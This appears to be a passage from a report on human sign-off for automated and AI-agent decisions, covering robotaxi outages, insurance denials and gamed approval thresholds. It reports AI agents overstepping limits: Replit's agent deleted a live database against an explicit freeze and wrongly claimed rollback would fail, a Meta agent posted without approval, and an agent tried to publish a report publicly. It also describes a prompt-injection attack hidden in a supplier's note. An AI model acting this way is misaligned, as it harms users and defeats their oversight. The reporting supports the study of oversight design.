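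The queue formula also assumes that requests arrive independently. When 40 requests arrive over five hours, at eight an hour, each is answered in half an hour on average. If all 40 arrive together, the average rises to about two hours, and the last answer takes four. Daily totals therefore greatly understate the delays when an event such as a power cut causes many agents to ask at the same moment.

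On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that the car then waits until someone answers, which is usually soon. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), in February about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. So few people can serve so many cars only if the cars rarely need help at the same time.

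For the first few hours of the power cut, the cars had little trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars motionless at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams that had nothing to do with dark lights.

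The stationary cars also harmed people who weren't using the service. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. City staff who could have cleared the road also had to wait for answers. They called the company's line for emergency services 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

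One car waiting at a junction holds up a few drivers, but several waiting together can block the road. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) includes this in its model of human review by making the harm from delay rise faster as the queue grows. A company that estimated this harm from a normal day, when each car waits alone, would employ too few staff to handle a power cut.

Waymo's main remedy was to change when its cars must ask a human for help. The company can now tell its cars that a region has lost power, and in that case "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager told city officials at a hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). When staff at New Zealand's accident insurer fell behind, it similarly let its software approve more claims.

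Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) partly supports this change. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the company had introduced the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment. But a person had confirmed some of those crossings. When Senator Edward Markey asked how often remote help alters a car's plan, Waymo gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes the confirmations prevented.

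The new rule may also suit a power cut better than other emergencies. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. After an earthquake, traffic lights might be out and the road beyond them broken, so cars would request human help more often and with better reason.

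### When pulling over does the harm

In an earlier crash in San Francisco, standing still would have been the safer choice. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a unit of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Koopman (2024) reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

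The manoeuvre was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise's cars would stay where they were after some collisions and pull out of traffic after many others. The software classified this collision as a side impact and had the car pull over. It also misjudged the car's position. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb, so pulling over would have made little difference to safety even if nobody had been under the car.

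Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least their permission before moving again. Waiting those few seconds would have hardly delayed other drivers, and staff had video of the pedestrian on the bonnet. If nobody had answered, the car could have stayed where it was until someone did.

Requiring every car to stay put after every bump would block roads, as Waymo's cars did. Cruise instead wrote an update that would keep a car stationary after a collision like this one. It installed the update on its supervised test cars and planned to install it on the driverless ones before they returned to the road. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fallback that works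 in nearly every case can therefore hide a serious flaw for a long time. Its designers also have to consider what happens if the software has misunderstood the situation, because that may be why the fallback was needed.

### Acting without an answer

Like the Cruise taxi, software agents have acted before anyone could object. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building a program with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. It deleted the live database anyway, removing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

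The agent had permission to help write the program but not to change the live data. That limit existed only as an instruction, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from deleting the data. In practice, the system acted by default, even though the user had asked for the opposite. Replit's chief executive said such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating the databases agents use for development from live ones.

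Lemkin recovered the data, so the lasting loss was much smaller than the deletion suggests. The agent had told him that Replit's rollback function wouldn't work, but it did. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that also reversed database changes. The loss could have been permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, so a person deciding whether to attempt recovery should check the backup system itself.

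In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, The Information reported. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed the advice, and this gave unauthorised staff access to sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours.

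Meta rated this as its second-most serious kind of security incident. It ended the exposure, said that "no user data was mishandled" and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Requiring sign-off for the post might not have prevented the incident, because the engineer could have found the advice plausible and approved it. A check before anyone changed access to the data would have been closer to the harm.

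Both agents acted without asking, rather than asking and then acting because nobody replied. The incidents therefore show how much damage an unreviewed action can do, but not how well a time limit or cancel window works.

They also can't show how often unreviewed actions go wrong. An agent that posts a correct answer or deletes an unwanted file without asking doesn't make the news. Many coding sessions run with all permission checks off, so such actions must be very common. The harm from waiting also goes largely unreported. A blocked ambulance gets coverage, but few people would write about an agent that stood idle all night waiting for an answer.

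An organisation can collect the missing figures itself. The product in *No Decision Without a Record* has an "observe" mode, which lets actions run but records those the policy would have refused. If the fund used this mode for actions it could undo, staff could later judge how many had been mistakes and what each had cost.

### Choosing the default

With those figures, the fund can compare the cost of waiting with the risk of acting without review. Let d be the cost per hour of delay and w the expected number of hours until someone answers. Let q be the chance that the action is wrong, c the share of wrong actions that the reviewer would stop, and L the loss from a wrong action after any recovery.

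Waiting for the reviewer costs d × w. Acting at once costs q × c × L more than acting after a review, because the reviewer would have missed some of the wrong actions anyway. The agent should go ahead if

d × w > q × c × L,

or, in terms of the hourly cost, if d > (q × c × L) ÷ w. Otherwise it should wait. Dividing q × c × L by d gives the longest wait that is worth accepting. The figures below are invented and use a catch rate of 80%.

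| Action | Cost of delay per hour | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Loss that review prevents, on average | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a weekly benefit | $5 | 2% | $1,000 | $16 | 3.2 hours |
| Delete old files without a backup | $0.10 | 2% | $50,000 | $800 | 11 months |
| Delete old files with a backup | $0.10 | 2% | $50 | $0.80 | 8 hours |
| Disconnect a server during a suspected theft | $3,600 | 10% | $100 | $8 | 8 seconds |

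The files without a backup need default-refuse, and the server needs default-act. The right default for the benefit payment depends on the expected wait. At 9.5 requests an hour, the two-hour wait costs $10, which is less than the $16 that review saves, so default-refuse is better. If the agent asks at 5 pm and nobody will look until 9 am, waiting costs $80, so default-act is better. Only the remaining wait matters, so an agent that has already waited six hours should keep waiting if it expects an answer in the next ten minutes.

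The choice of default also depends on spending on reviewers and backups. More reviewers shorten the wait, which makes default-refuse less harmful, and a tested backup reduces the loss from a wrong action, which makes default-act safer. The two deletions in the table differ only in the backup, so the fund may benefit more from buying storage than from buying reviewers' time.

The formula treats each hour of delay as equally harmful, which is wrong when there is a deadline. If a renewal is due at midnight, waiting until the evening does no harm, but missing the deadline causes the entire loss. Suppose a missed renewal costs an entitled claimant $1,200, a mistaken one costs the fund $1,000, and 98% of renewals are correct. If no reviewer will answer before midnight, letting the benefit lapse costs $1,176 on average and renewing it costs $20. The agent should therefore ask early, wait until shortly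 before midnight, and renew if nobody has answered. A claimant or an agent wanting to avoid review could exploit this rule by submitting the request at the last minute.

The formula also treats each action separately, but many of the actions in a surge that fills the queue can be wrong for the same reason. If a faulty update made the claims agent pay everyone twice, default-act would send thousands of duplicate payments before morning. The fund can limit this by capping the number and total value of payments the agent may make without an answer, and holding the rest. Some correct payments would then arrive late, so the fund should put first the claimants whom a delay would hurt most.

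## How much the person who signs catches

Human sign-off can stop only the mistakes the reviewer notices. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The calculation of how long an agent should wait before making a weekly benefit payment assumed that reviewers stop 80% of wrong actions. At that rate, review saves $16 per payment and is worth a wait of up to 3.2 hours. At 13.6%, it would save $2.72 and be worth a wait of about half an hour.

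### One dangerous command in a session

A research vendor recruited the testers, who worked with a coding agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

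The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so together the two would have stopped 943, or about 90%.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| A command runs only if both approve | 943 | 89.6% |
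| A command runs if either approves | 137 | 13.0% |

Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have added almost no protection, while letting the person overrule every block would have removed most of it. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the testers saw an ordinary prompt, and someone who knew that the classifier had blocked a command would presumably check it more carefully.

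The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer predicts this decline. But people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth, so part of the decline could reflect who was still being tested by then. Placing the dangerous command at random would have helped separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

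The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own project is at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual, and real dangers are often less obvious than these commands. The true rate for working programmers could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier's.

Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. Without that figure, the catch rate is weak evidence of skill, because a tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would catch the same share. In ordinary use, people refuse only 3% of prompts. This suggests that the testers recognised some of the danger, although they may differ from ordinary users in other ways.

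### Commands and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The figure alone can't prove this, because if 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The 39% also doesn't show that users catch many errors in plans, since they may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one.

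The contrast still suggests that it may be better to show a person a plan than a command. A plan describes the work in ordinary words, so users can check it against what they want. A command interrupts the work, and the user has to figure out what a line of code will do. The programmer who wanted old branches cleaned up might approve a long deletion command without noticing that it affects the shared server, but would probably object to a plan that mentioned this. A plan is also easy to change because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

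The insurance fund's manager could approve a plan to pay every sprain claim under $500 that week and refer the rest, instead of approving 200 payments one at a time. The manager could then spend ten minutes on the plan and look at a few of the claims it covers.

But approving a plan doesn't help if the agent departs from it. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode stopped it. The employee could have approved a sensible upload plan that gave no hint of this. The software therefore has to compare each later step with the approved plan and request approval again when they differ.

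### Four screens for the same request

Some harmful steps look harmless even to a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An attacker's instruction, hidden in a supplier's note, leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the tool, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

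The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer decided 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
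| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log screen, with a linked statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the reviewer reads in the statement of the consequence that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the attachment would go to the auditor if sent. Each claim links to the events behind it. The reviewer still has to judge whether this breaks the user's instructions, because the screen doesn't show that it does.

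The drop from 55.0% to 24.2% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and one person's six decisions are not independent of each other. If each volunteer counts as only one observation, a rough calculation still puts the improvement between 2 and 60 percentage points.

It is much less clear that the linked statement works better than the log. The adjusted estimate is a 7.9-point reduction in unsafe approvals, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The statement didn't help with harmful requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

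The fall in legitimate approvals, from 110 of 120 to 103, could also be due to chance. If it is real, it matters more outside the laboratory, where harmful requests are rarer. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, replacing the short description with the linked statement would lead signers to refuse about three more harmful requests and about 58 more legitimate ones. Those extra refusals would be worth accepting for bank transfers to strangers, but not for calendar invitations.

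The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the software that traces these consequences detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses one, a reviewer who relies on its statements may approve the request more readily than someone who had to read the whole log. Hossain and colleagues raise this danger and say it needs to be tested next.

### Relying on the machine

One danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call the first kind of mistake an omission error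 and the second a commission error. Omission errors are unrelated to omission bias, the preference for inaction.

Hossain and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of AI agents with similar findings. In *"Are You Sure?"*, Xinfeng Li and colleagues found that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them. In *Overseeing agents without constant oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but gave them more false confidence. Anthropic's testers may have made a similar mistake if a long run of sensible commands led them to trust the dangerous one.

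If the fund uses a one-sided gate that requires a signature only for refusals, its reviewers will miss every claim the agent wrongly approves, because they never see approvals. They can still follow the agent when it wrongly refuses a claim. In the earlier example, doing so left 729 wrong refusals instead of 45.

Hiding the agent's recommendation from reviewers is a common remedy. But when only refusals need sign-off, reviewers can infer that the agent recommended refusal, as Canada's visa officers can, unless the fund also sends them some claims that the agent approved.

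### Denials signed in batches

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used human sign-off for denials on a huge scale. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares a claim with a list of the treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. The system can approve a claim that matches, but a company doctor has to sign the denial of one that doesn't. This arrangement formally matches what many state laws now require.

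In March 2023, ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months.

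One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though only such a test could have found one. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

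PxDx also changed which claims Cigna refused. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected about 17,800 more denials a year and a saving of $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than a full review would have cost. The requirement for a doctor's signature had therefore protected patients with small claims partly by making refusals expensive. Signing in batches removed that protection, even though a doctor still had to sign.

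Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the report was "biased and incomplete" and that PxDx speeds up payment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which it filed with the patients who are suing it, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before signing. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

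Part of the patients' lawsuit can proceed. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not reasonably read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also found that the patients had adequately alleged that Cigna broke a California law that lets only a qualified clinician deny care as unnecessary. The judge added that a doctor allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm at 1.2 seconds a request.

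At this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also dismissed the patients' direct claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients had no other claim to pursue, because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not processed their claims. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed that the patients apply by 29 October to represent everyone affected, and that Cigna reply by 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

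If other courts follow the judge's reasoning, a signature alone won't satisfy a law that requires a clinician to decide. That would probably help a patient in Texas more than one in Nebraska, where the law uses the looser "sole basis" wording.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under British law, an organisation must provide extra safeguards when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and was made without "meaningful human involvement". In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, then the UK's data protection regulator, says the person should review the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the decision.

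These conditions apply to every decision, so checking a sample isn't enough. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and helping to design the system or typing in its data doesn't count. In the ICO's example of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the records before deciding whether to issue a warning.

Such a test would be hard to apply to Cigna's case. Even by the company's own account, its doctors looked mainly at codes and a coverage policy, and a British regulator would have to decide whether those were the relevant data. They don't seem to have been for van Terheyden's blood test, because a diagnosis code doesn't explain why his doctor suspected a deficiency.

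Organisations also misjudge how much human involvement their decisions have. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. The Information Commission replaced the ICO in September, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator has also asked companies for evidence about AI agents to inform a statutory code.

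The ICO's conditions make a good review possible, but meeting them doesn't show whether it works. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command before it ran, but still approved most of the dangerous ones. An organisation can test its reviewers the same way, by planting invented cases that they should stop. With 100 planted cases, the fund would know its reviewers' catch rate to within about ten percentage points. It could also plant cases they should let through, to check that they weren't simply refusing more.

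### Fewer cases and more bad ones

A narrow gate sends reviewers fewer cases, and if it selects them well, a larger share of those cases are harmful. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests a month, of which 100 are harmful. A broad gate sends all 10,000 to a reviewer. A narrow gate sends 500, including 90 of the harmful ones. Suppose reviewers perform like the volunteers who saw the short description, stopping 45% of harmful requests and refusing 8.3% of legitimate ones.

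| | Broad gate | Narrow gate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 10,000 | 500 |
| Share that are harmful | 1% | 18% |
| Harmful requests stopped | 45 | About 40 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 825 | 34 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 5% | 54% |

The narrow gate stops about five fewer harmful requests but avoids almost 800 needless refusals. The reviewer is equally good in both columns, so this advantage comes entirely from which requests each gate sends for review.

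The narrow gate does even better if people catch a smaller share of harmful requests when these are rare. If reviewers at the broad gate stopped only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would catch about 14 of the 100, compared with 40 at the narrow gate. At those two catch rates, the narrow gate would catch more as long as it selected at least 30 of the 100 harmful requests.

The saved time could also go toward a better screen. At the volunteers' speeds, 10,000 decisions with the short description would take about 45 hours, while 500 with the linked statement would take less than five. The reviewer would then stop about 68 harmful requests but also refuse 58 legitimate ones.

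Some evidence suggests that people catch a smaller share of harmful requests when those requests are rare. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, for whom half the requests were harmful, stopped 45% of them with the barest screen, while Anthropic's testers, who faced one dangerous command in a session, stopped 13.6%. But the tasks and the people were different, and neither study varied the share of harmful requests. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often objects appeared in artificial images of luggage, and volunteers missed a larger share of the objects when they were rare. Searching a picture is unlike judging a command or an insurance claim, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

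For the fund, this favours the gate on refusals. In the earlier example, 36% of the agent's refusals are wrong but only 2.3% of its approvals are. A reviewer of approvals would see about one invalid claim in every 44 files and might soon stop expecting any. If their catch rate fell from 80% to 13.6%, the gate on approvals would stop 54 invalid claims a month instead of 320. A reviewer of refusals might come to expect mistakes and overturn too many correct refusals.

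Cigna's system covered only denials and still produced 300,000 cases in two months, so requiring sign-off for only one kind of decision doesn't necessarily keep the number of cases small. Its doctors also had little chance to learn which denials were wrong if only about 5% of patients appealed. A reviewer who never hears about mistakes may act as though there were none. The fund could reduce this risk by having a second person recheck a random sample of signed refusals and tell the reviewers what they missed.

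## How one-sided gates are gamed

A one-sided gate requires review for only one kind of decision, so anyone who wants to avoid delay or scrutiny has a reason to turn their case into the kind that isn't reviewed. They can rename a decision, let a deadline settle it, keep its value under the limit that triggers review, or shape an application to suit automatic approval, and even a careful reviewer can't stop a decision that never reaches them. These tactics don't require dishonesty, because people can follow a rule exactly as written and still defeat its purpose.

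### Refusals under another name

Suppose a law lets only a clinician deny a treatment. An insurer's software could still approve six sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor asked for twelve, or ask for more records and leave the request open. The patient goes without some or all of the care, but nobody has issued a denial, so no clinician has to review the case.

American states differ in which AI decisions about care they restrict. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), California and Nebraska restrict the use of AI to "deny, delay, or modify" care, while Arizona's law covers only denials. Iowa's 2026 law uses the words "deny, delay, or downgrade", as The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reports.

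Arizona passed its narrow law a year after California passed its wider one, so the wording has not widened steadily over time. California's bill was both narrowed and widened before it became law. The original version would have required physicians to supervise AI used to "approve, modify, or deny" requests, according to DataGuidance (2024). The final law dropped approvals, which made it one-sided, and added delays. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that the state's older insurance law already listed delaying and modifying care alongside denying it, so the drafters had a wider list available.

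America's private Medicare Advantage plans provide a documented case of renaming. When a plan makes an "organization determination", a formal decision about coverage, it must notify the patient, who can appeal. A summary by the medical society ACR says the agency in charge, CMS, found that some plans did not count decisions made during a hospital stay as organization determinations. These included withdrawing approval for an admission and downgrading a patient from inpatient to outpatient. The American College of Physician Advisors complains in its *Comment for CMS 4208 P* that plans called such decisions "contractual denials" or "payment decisions", even when the hospital had not yet asked for payment.

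CMS described this as a misinterpretation of the rules, so it may not have been deliberate. In April 2025, CMS (2025) clarified that the appeal rules also cover decisions made during treatment. It also barred plans from reopening an approved admission except for obvious error or fraud.

### Defining a decision by its result

A rule is harder to avoid if it describes the result of a decision instead of naming the decision. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) does this for downcoding. A doctor's bill gives each service a code, and insurers pay more for the codes for longer or more difficult visits. An insurer that downcodes a bill pays for a simpler service than the doctor reported. The doctor still receives some money, so the insurer hasn't denied the claim.

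Indiana's definition of downcoding covers changes an insurer makes to the code or the payment that leave the doctor with less. Since July 2026, an insurer that downcodes a claim for lack of medical necessity may not rely solely on an automated tool, and an employee or contractor must review the patient's medical record. The insurer must also give its reasons and let doctors appeal similar cases in batches. Batch appeals matter because software can cut thousands of bills by amounts too small to contest one at a time.

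Illinois's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*, which takes effect in 2028, requires a person to make or review every downcoding decision, whatever the reason for it. But the act defines downcoding as a change to the level of the code, so an insurer that kept the code and paid less for it would arguably fall outside the definition. Indiana's definition would cover that case, but its requirement for human review depends on the insurer's stated reason. An insurer that called the doctor's code inaccurate, rather than the care unnecessary, might avoid human review.

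Indiana also bars doctors and hospitals from using an automated tool to submit a claim unless a person involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it. Their incentive is the opposite of insurers', since they are paid more for a higher billing code.

The insurance fund could likewise define an adverse decision as any case where the claimant has received less than they asked for after 30 days. This would cover a denial, a reduced award and an unanswered request for papers. It would also cover claimants who asked for too much or forgot to send a form, so reviewers would have more to read. Several places already have laws that define decisions by their results, but the laws are too new for anyone to know whether patients receive more of the care they need.

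### Declining a claim before the deadline

A rule that treats delay as a refusal needs a deadline. New Zealand's *Accident Compensation Act 2001* sets deadlines for ACC, the accident insurer whose software may accept claims but not decline them. ACC has 21 days to decide an ordinary claim and two months for a complicated one, such as an injury caused by medical treatment. If it needs more information, it can extend either limit to four months. Only complicated claims can take longer, up to nine months if the claimant agrees.

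If ACC misses the deadline, the law treats it as having accepted the claim. ACC can revise that decision later, but it can't recover what it has already paid unless it considers that the claimant intentionally misled it.

ACC avoids the default by declining claims it hasn't finished investigating. In a reply to a member of the public, ACC (2026) said that if staff are still investigating as the final deadline approaches, it tells the claimant that it has declined the claim but is continuing to investigate. It records the reason as "Cover Timeframes Expired".

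| Year the claimant lodged the claim | Claims declined for this reason |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,105 |
| 2019 | 3,066 |
| 2021 | 4,146 |
| 2023 | 5,728 |
| 2025 | 9,136 |

The total since 2016 is 40,694, including claims that ACC later accepted. The 2025 figure will probably grow, because ACC compiled the table in early March 2026, before some claims from late 2025 had reached their final deadlines. These claims are a tiny share of the more than two million ACC receives each year. But if ACC still declines about 4% of claims, roughly one decline in nine now happens this way.

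ACC explains the practice by saying that a decline, unlike an open investigation, gives the claimant something to challenge. It adds that some claimants have stopped responding, and that it reassesses a claim when new information arrives. ACC's *Cover decision timeframes policy* also forbids staff to hold a finished decision until its due date.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a claimant whose claim ACC accepted by default would have nothing to challenge. ACC also doesn't have to decline a claim to keep investigating it. In an earlier letter, ACC (2016) said that it may keep investigating after the time limits without the claimant's agreement, and may revise a decision any number of times. Declining the claim mainly determines who bears the cost of the wait. If ACC declines, the claimant goes without support, whereas if it accepts by default, it makes payments it may never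 recover. Still, ACC has a legal duty to decide on time, so it can't plan to miss the deadline.

Judge Spiller's 2023 ruling in *Rapatini v Accident Compensation Corporation* shows how little investigation can precede such a decline. ACC had told a former forestry worker with a back injury that it would decide her claim by 5 November 2020. It declined the claim on 4 November because it lacked information. It had not completed a medical review, and it wrongly believed it had asked her for more details. The judge held that automatic acceptance depends only on whether ACC meets the deadline, however poor its investigation.

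The judge upheld ACC's decision to decline her claim because the medical evidence at the time didn't connect her injury to the accident. A panel of ACC's clinical advisers later attributed her symptoms mainly to gradual wear. ACC may have been right to decline the claim, but it hadn't done enough work to know that when it made the decision.

Requiring human sign-off for refusals doesn't prevent this, because ACC's staff already issue these declines. As when Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, a person takes responsibility for a decision without necessarily having examined its merits. A stricter rule could treat a decline for lack of time as a missed deadline and give the claimant provisional support. That would cost more, and the fund would sometimes pay people who had ignored requests for information. The fund would have to test this proposal.

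### Contracts just under the limit

Many sign-off rules apply only above a certain amount of money. Evidence of how people respond to such rules comes from government purchasing, where larger contracts must go through more demanding procedures. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) examines Colombian records of 8.6 million purchasing processes, about half a million of which used the competitive procedures it tests.

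Colombian buyers estimate the value of each purchase themselves. Below one limit they can use a quick small-purchase procedure, and above another, ten times higher, they generally need a full public tender. The limits depend on the buyer's budget and change every January with the minimum wage. For the smallest buyers, the small-purchase limit rose from 36.4 million pesos in 2024 to 39.9 million in 2025. Contracts cluster near a limit, and the cluster moved when the limit did, which suggests that the limit causes the clustering rather than a preference for round numbers.

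Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimated how many purchases would fall just below each limit if values followed a smooth curve. In the 5% just below the small-purchase limit, they found 49,631 more purchases than expected, or 86% of all purchases there. Below the tender limit, the excess was 3,157, or 63%. When they repeated the calculation with the previous year's limits, the excess disappeared. Consulting contracts, to which the tender limit doesn't apply, showed no excess below it either.

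Colombian law lets buyers add up to half of a contract's original value after awarding it, and 46.2% of the contracts clustered below the tender limit ended up above it. A check of only the value at award can't detect this, because the additions come later.

A buyer can also stay under a limit by splitting one large purchase into several small ones. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that purchases just below the small-purchase limit were no more likely than others to fall within 45 days of another purchase of the same type by the same buyer. When the supplier also had to be the same, they were slightly more likely to, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2%. Splitting therefore seems to explain little of the cluster, although the test would miss purchases spread over a longer period. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), who studied only Colombia's national buyers in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract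 Splitting in Public Procurement*, also found that buyers at the lower limit mostly reduce the value of a single contract, but they concluded that splitting is the main method at the higher limit.

A limit that determines who must approve a contract is closer to a sign-off rule. In late 2022, the Philippine public works department introduced an approval limit of 150 million pesos. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) reports that before then, 2 to 20 contracts a year with competing bidders had budgets up to 5% below that amount. There were 91 in 2023, 408 in 2024 and 404 in 2025, although the 2025 records stop in October. Budgets just below the limit were more common where certain firms repeatedly lost to the same competitor, a pattern that can indicate rigged bidding but doesn't prove it.

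Avoiding a limit isn't always harmful. Contracts clustered just below Colombia's tender limit attracted 3.52 bidders on average, compared with 6.97 just above it, but ordinary contracts of the same size attracted almost as few. Most of the gap may therefore come from the simpler procedure. Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm at the lower limit. Carril's *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2022) found that American federal contracts performed worse when they received more scrutiny. But Palguta and Pertold (2017) found that manipulated Czech contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. A fund that finds many payments just under its limit should check what they were for before assuming fraud, because the limit may be too low.

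Removing a limit removes the cluster of purchases below it. Chile abolished one of its purchasing thresholds in 2024, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no excess of purchases below it in 2025 and 2026. Changing a limit every year doesn't work as well. In Colombia, buyers adjusted to each change.

### Limits on the total

If the fund's agent may make any payment under $1,000 without sign-off, it can make 50 payments of $900, for a total of $45,000. A reviewer who saw only one of them would probably approve it, because $900 is an ordinary amount.

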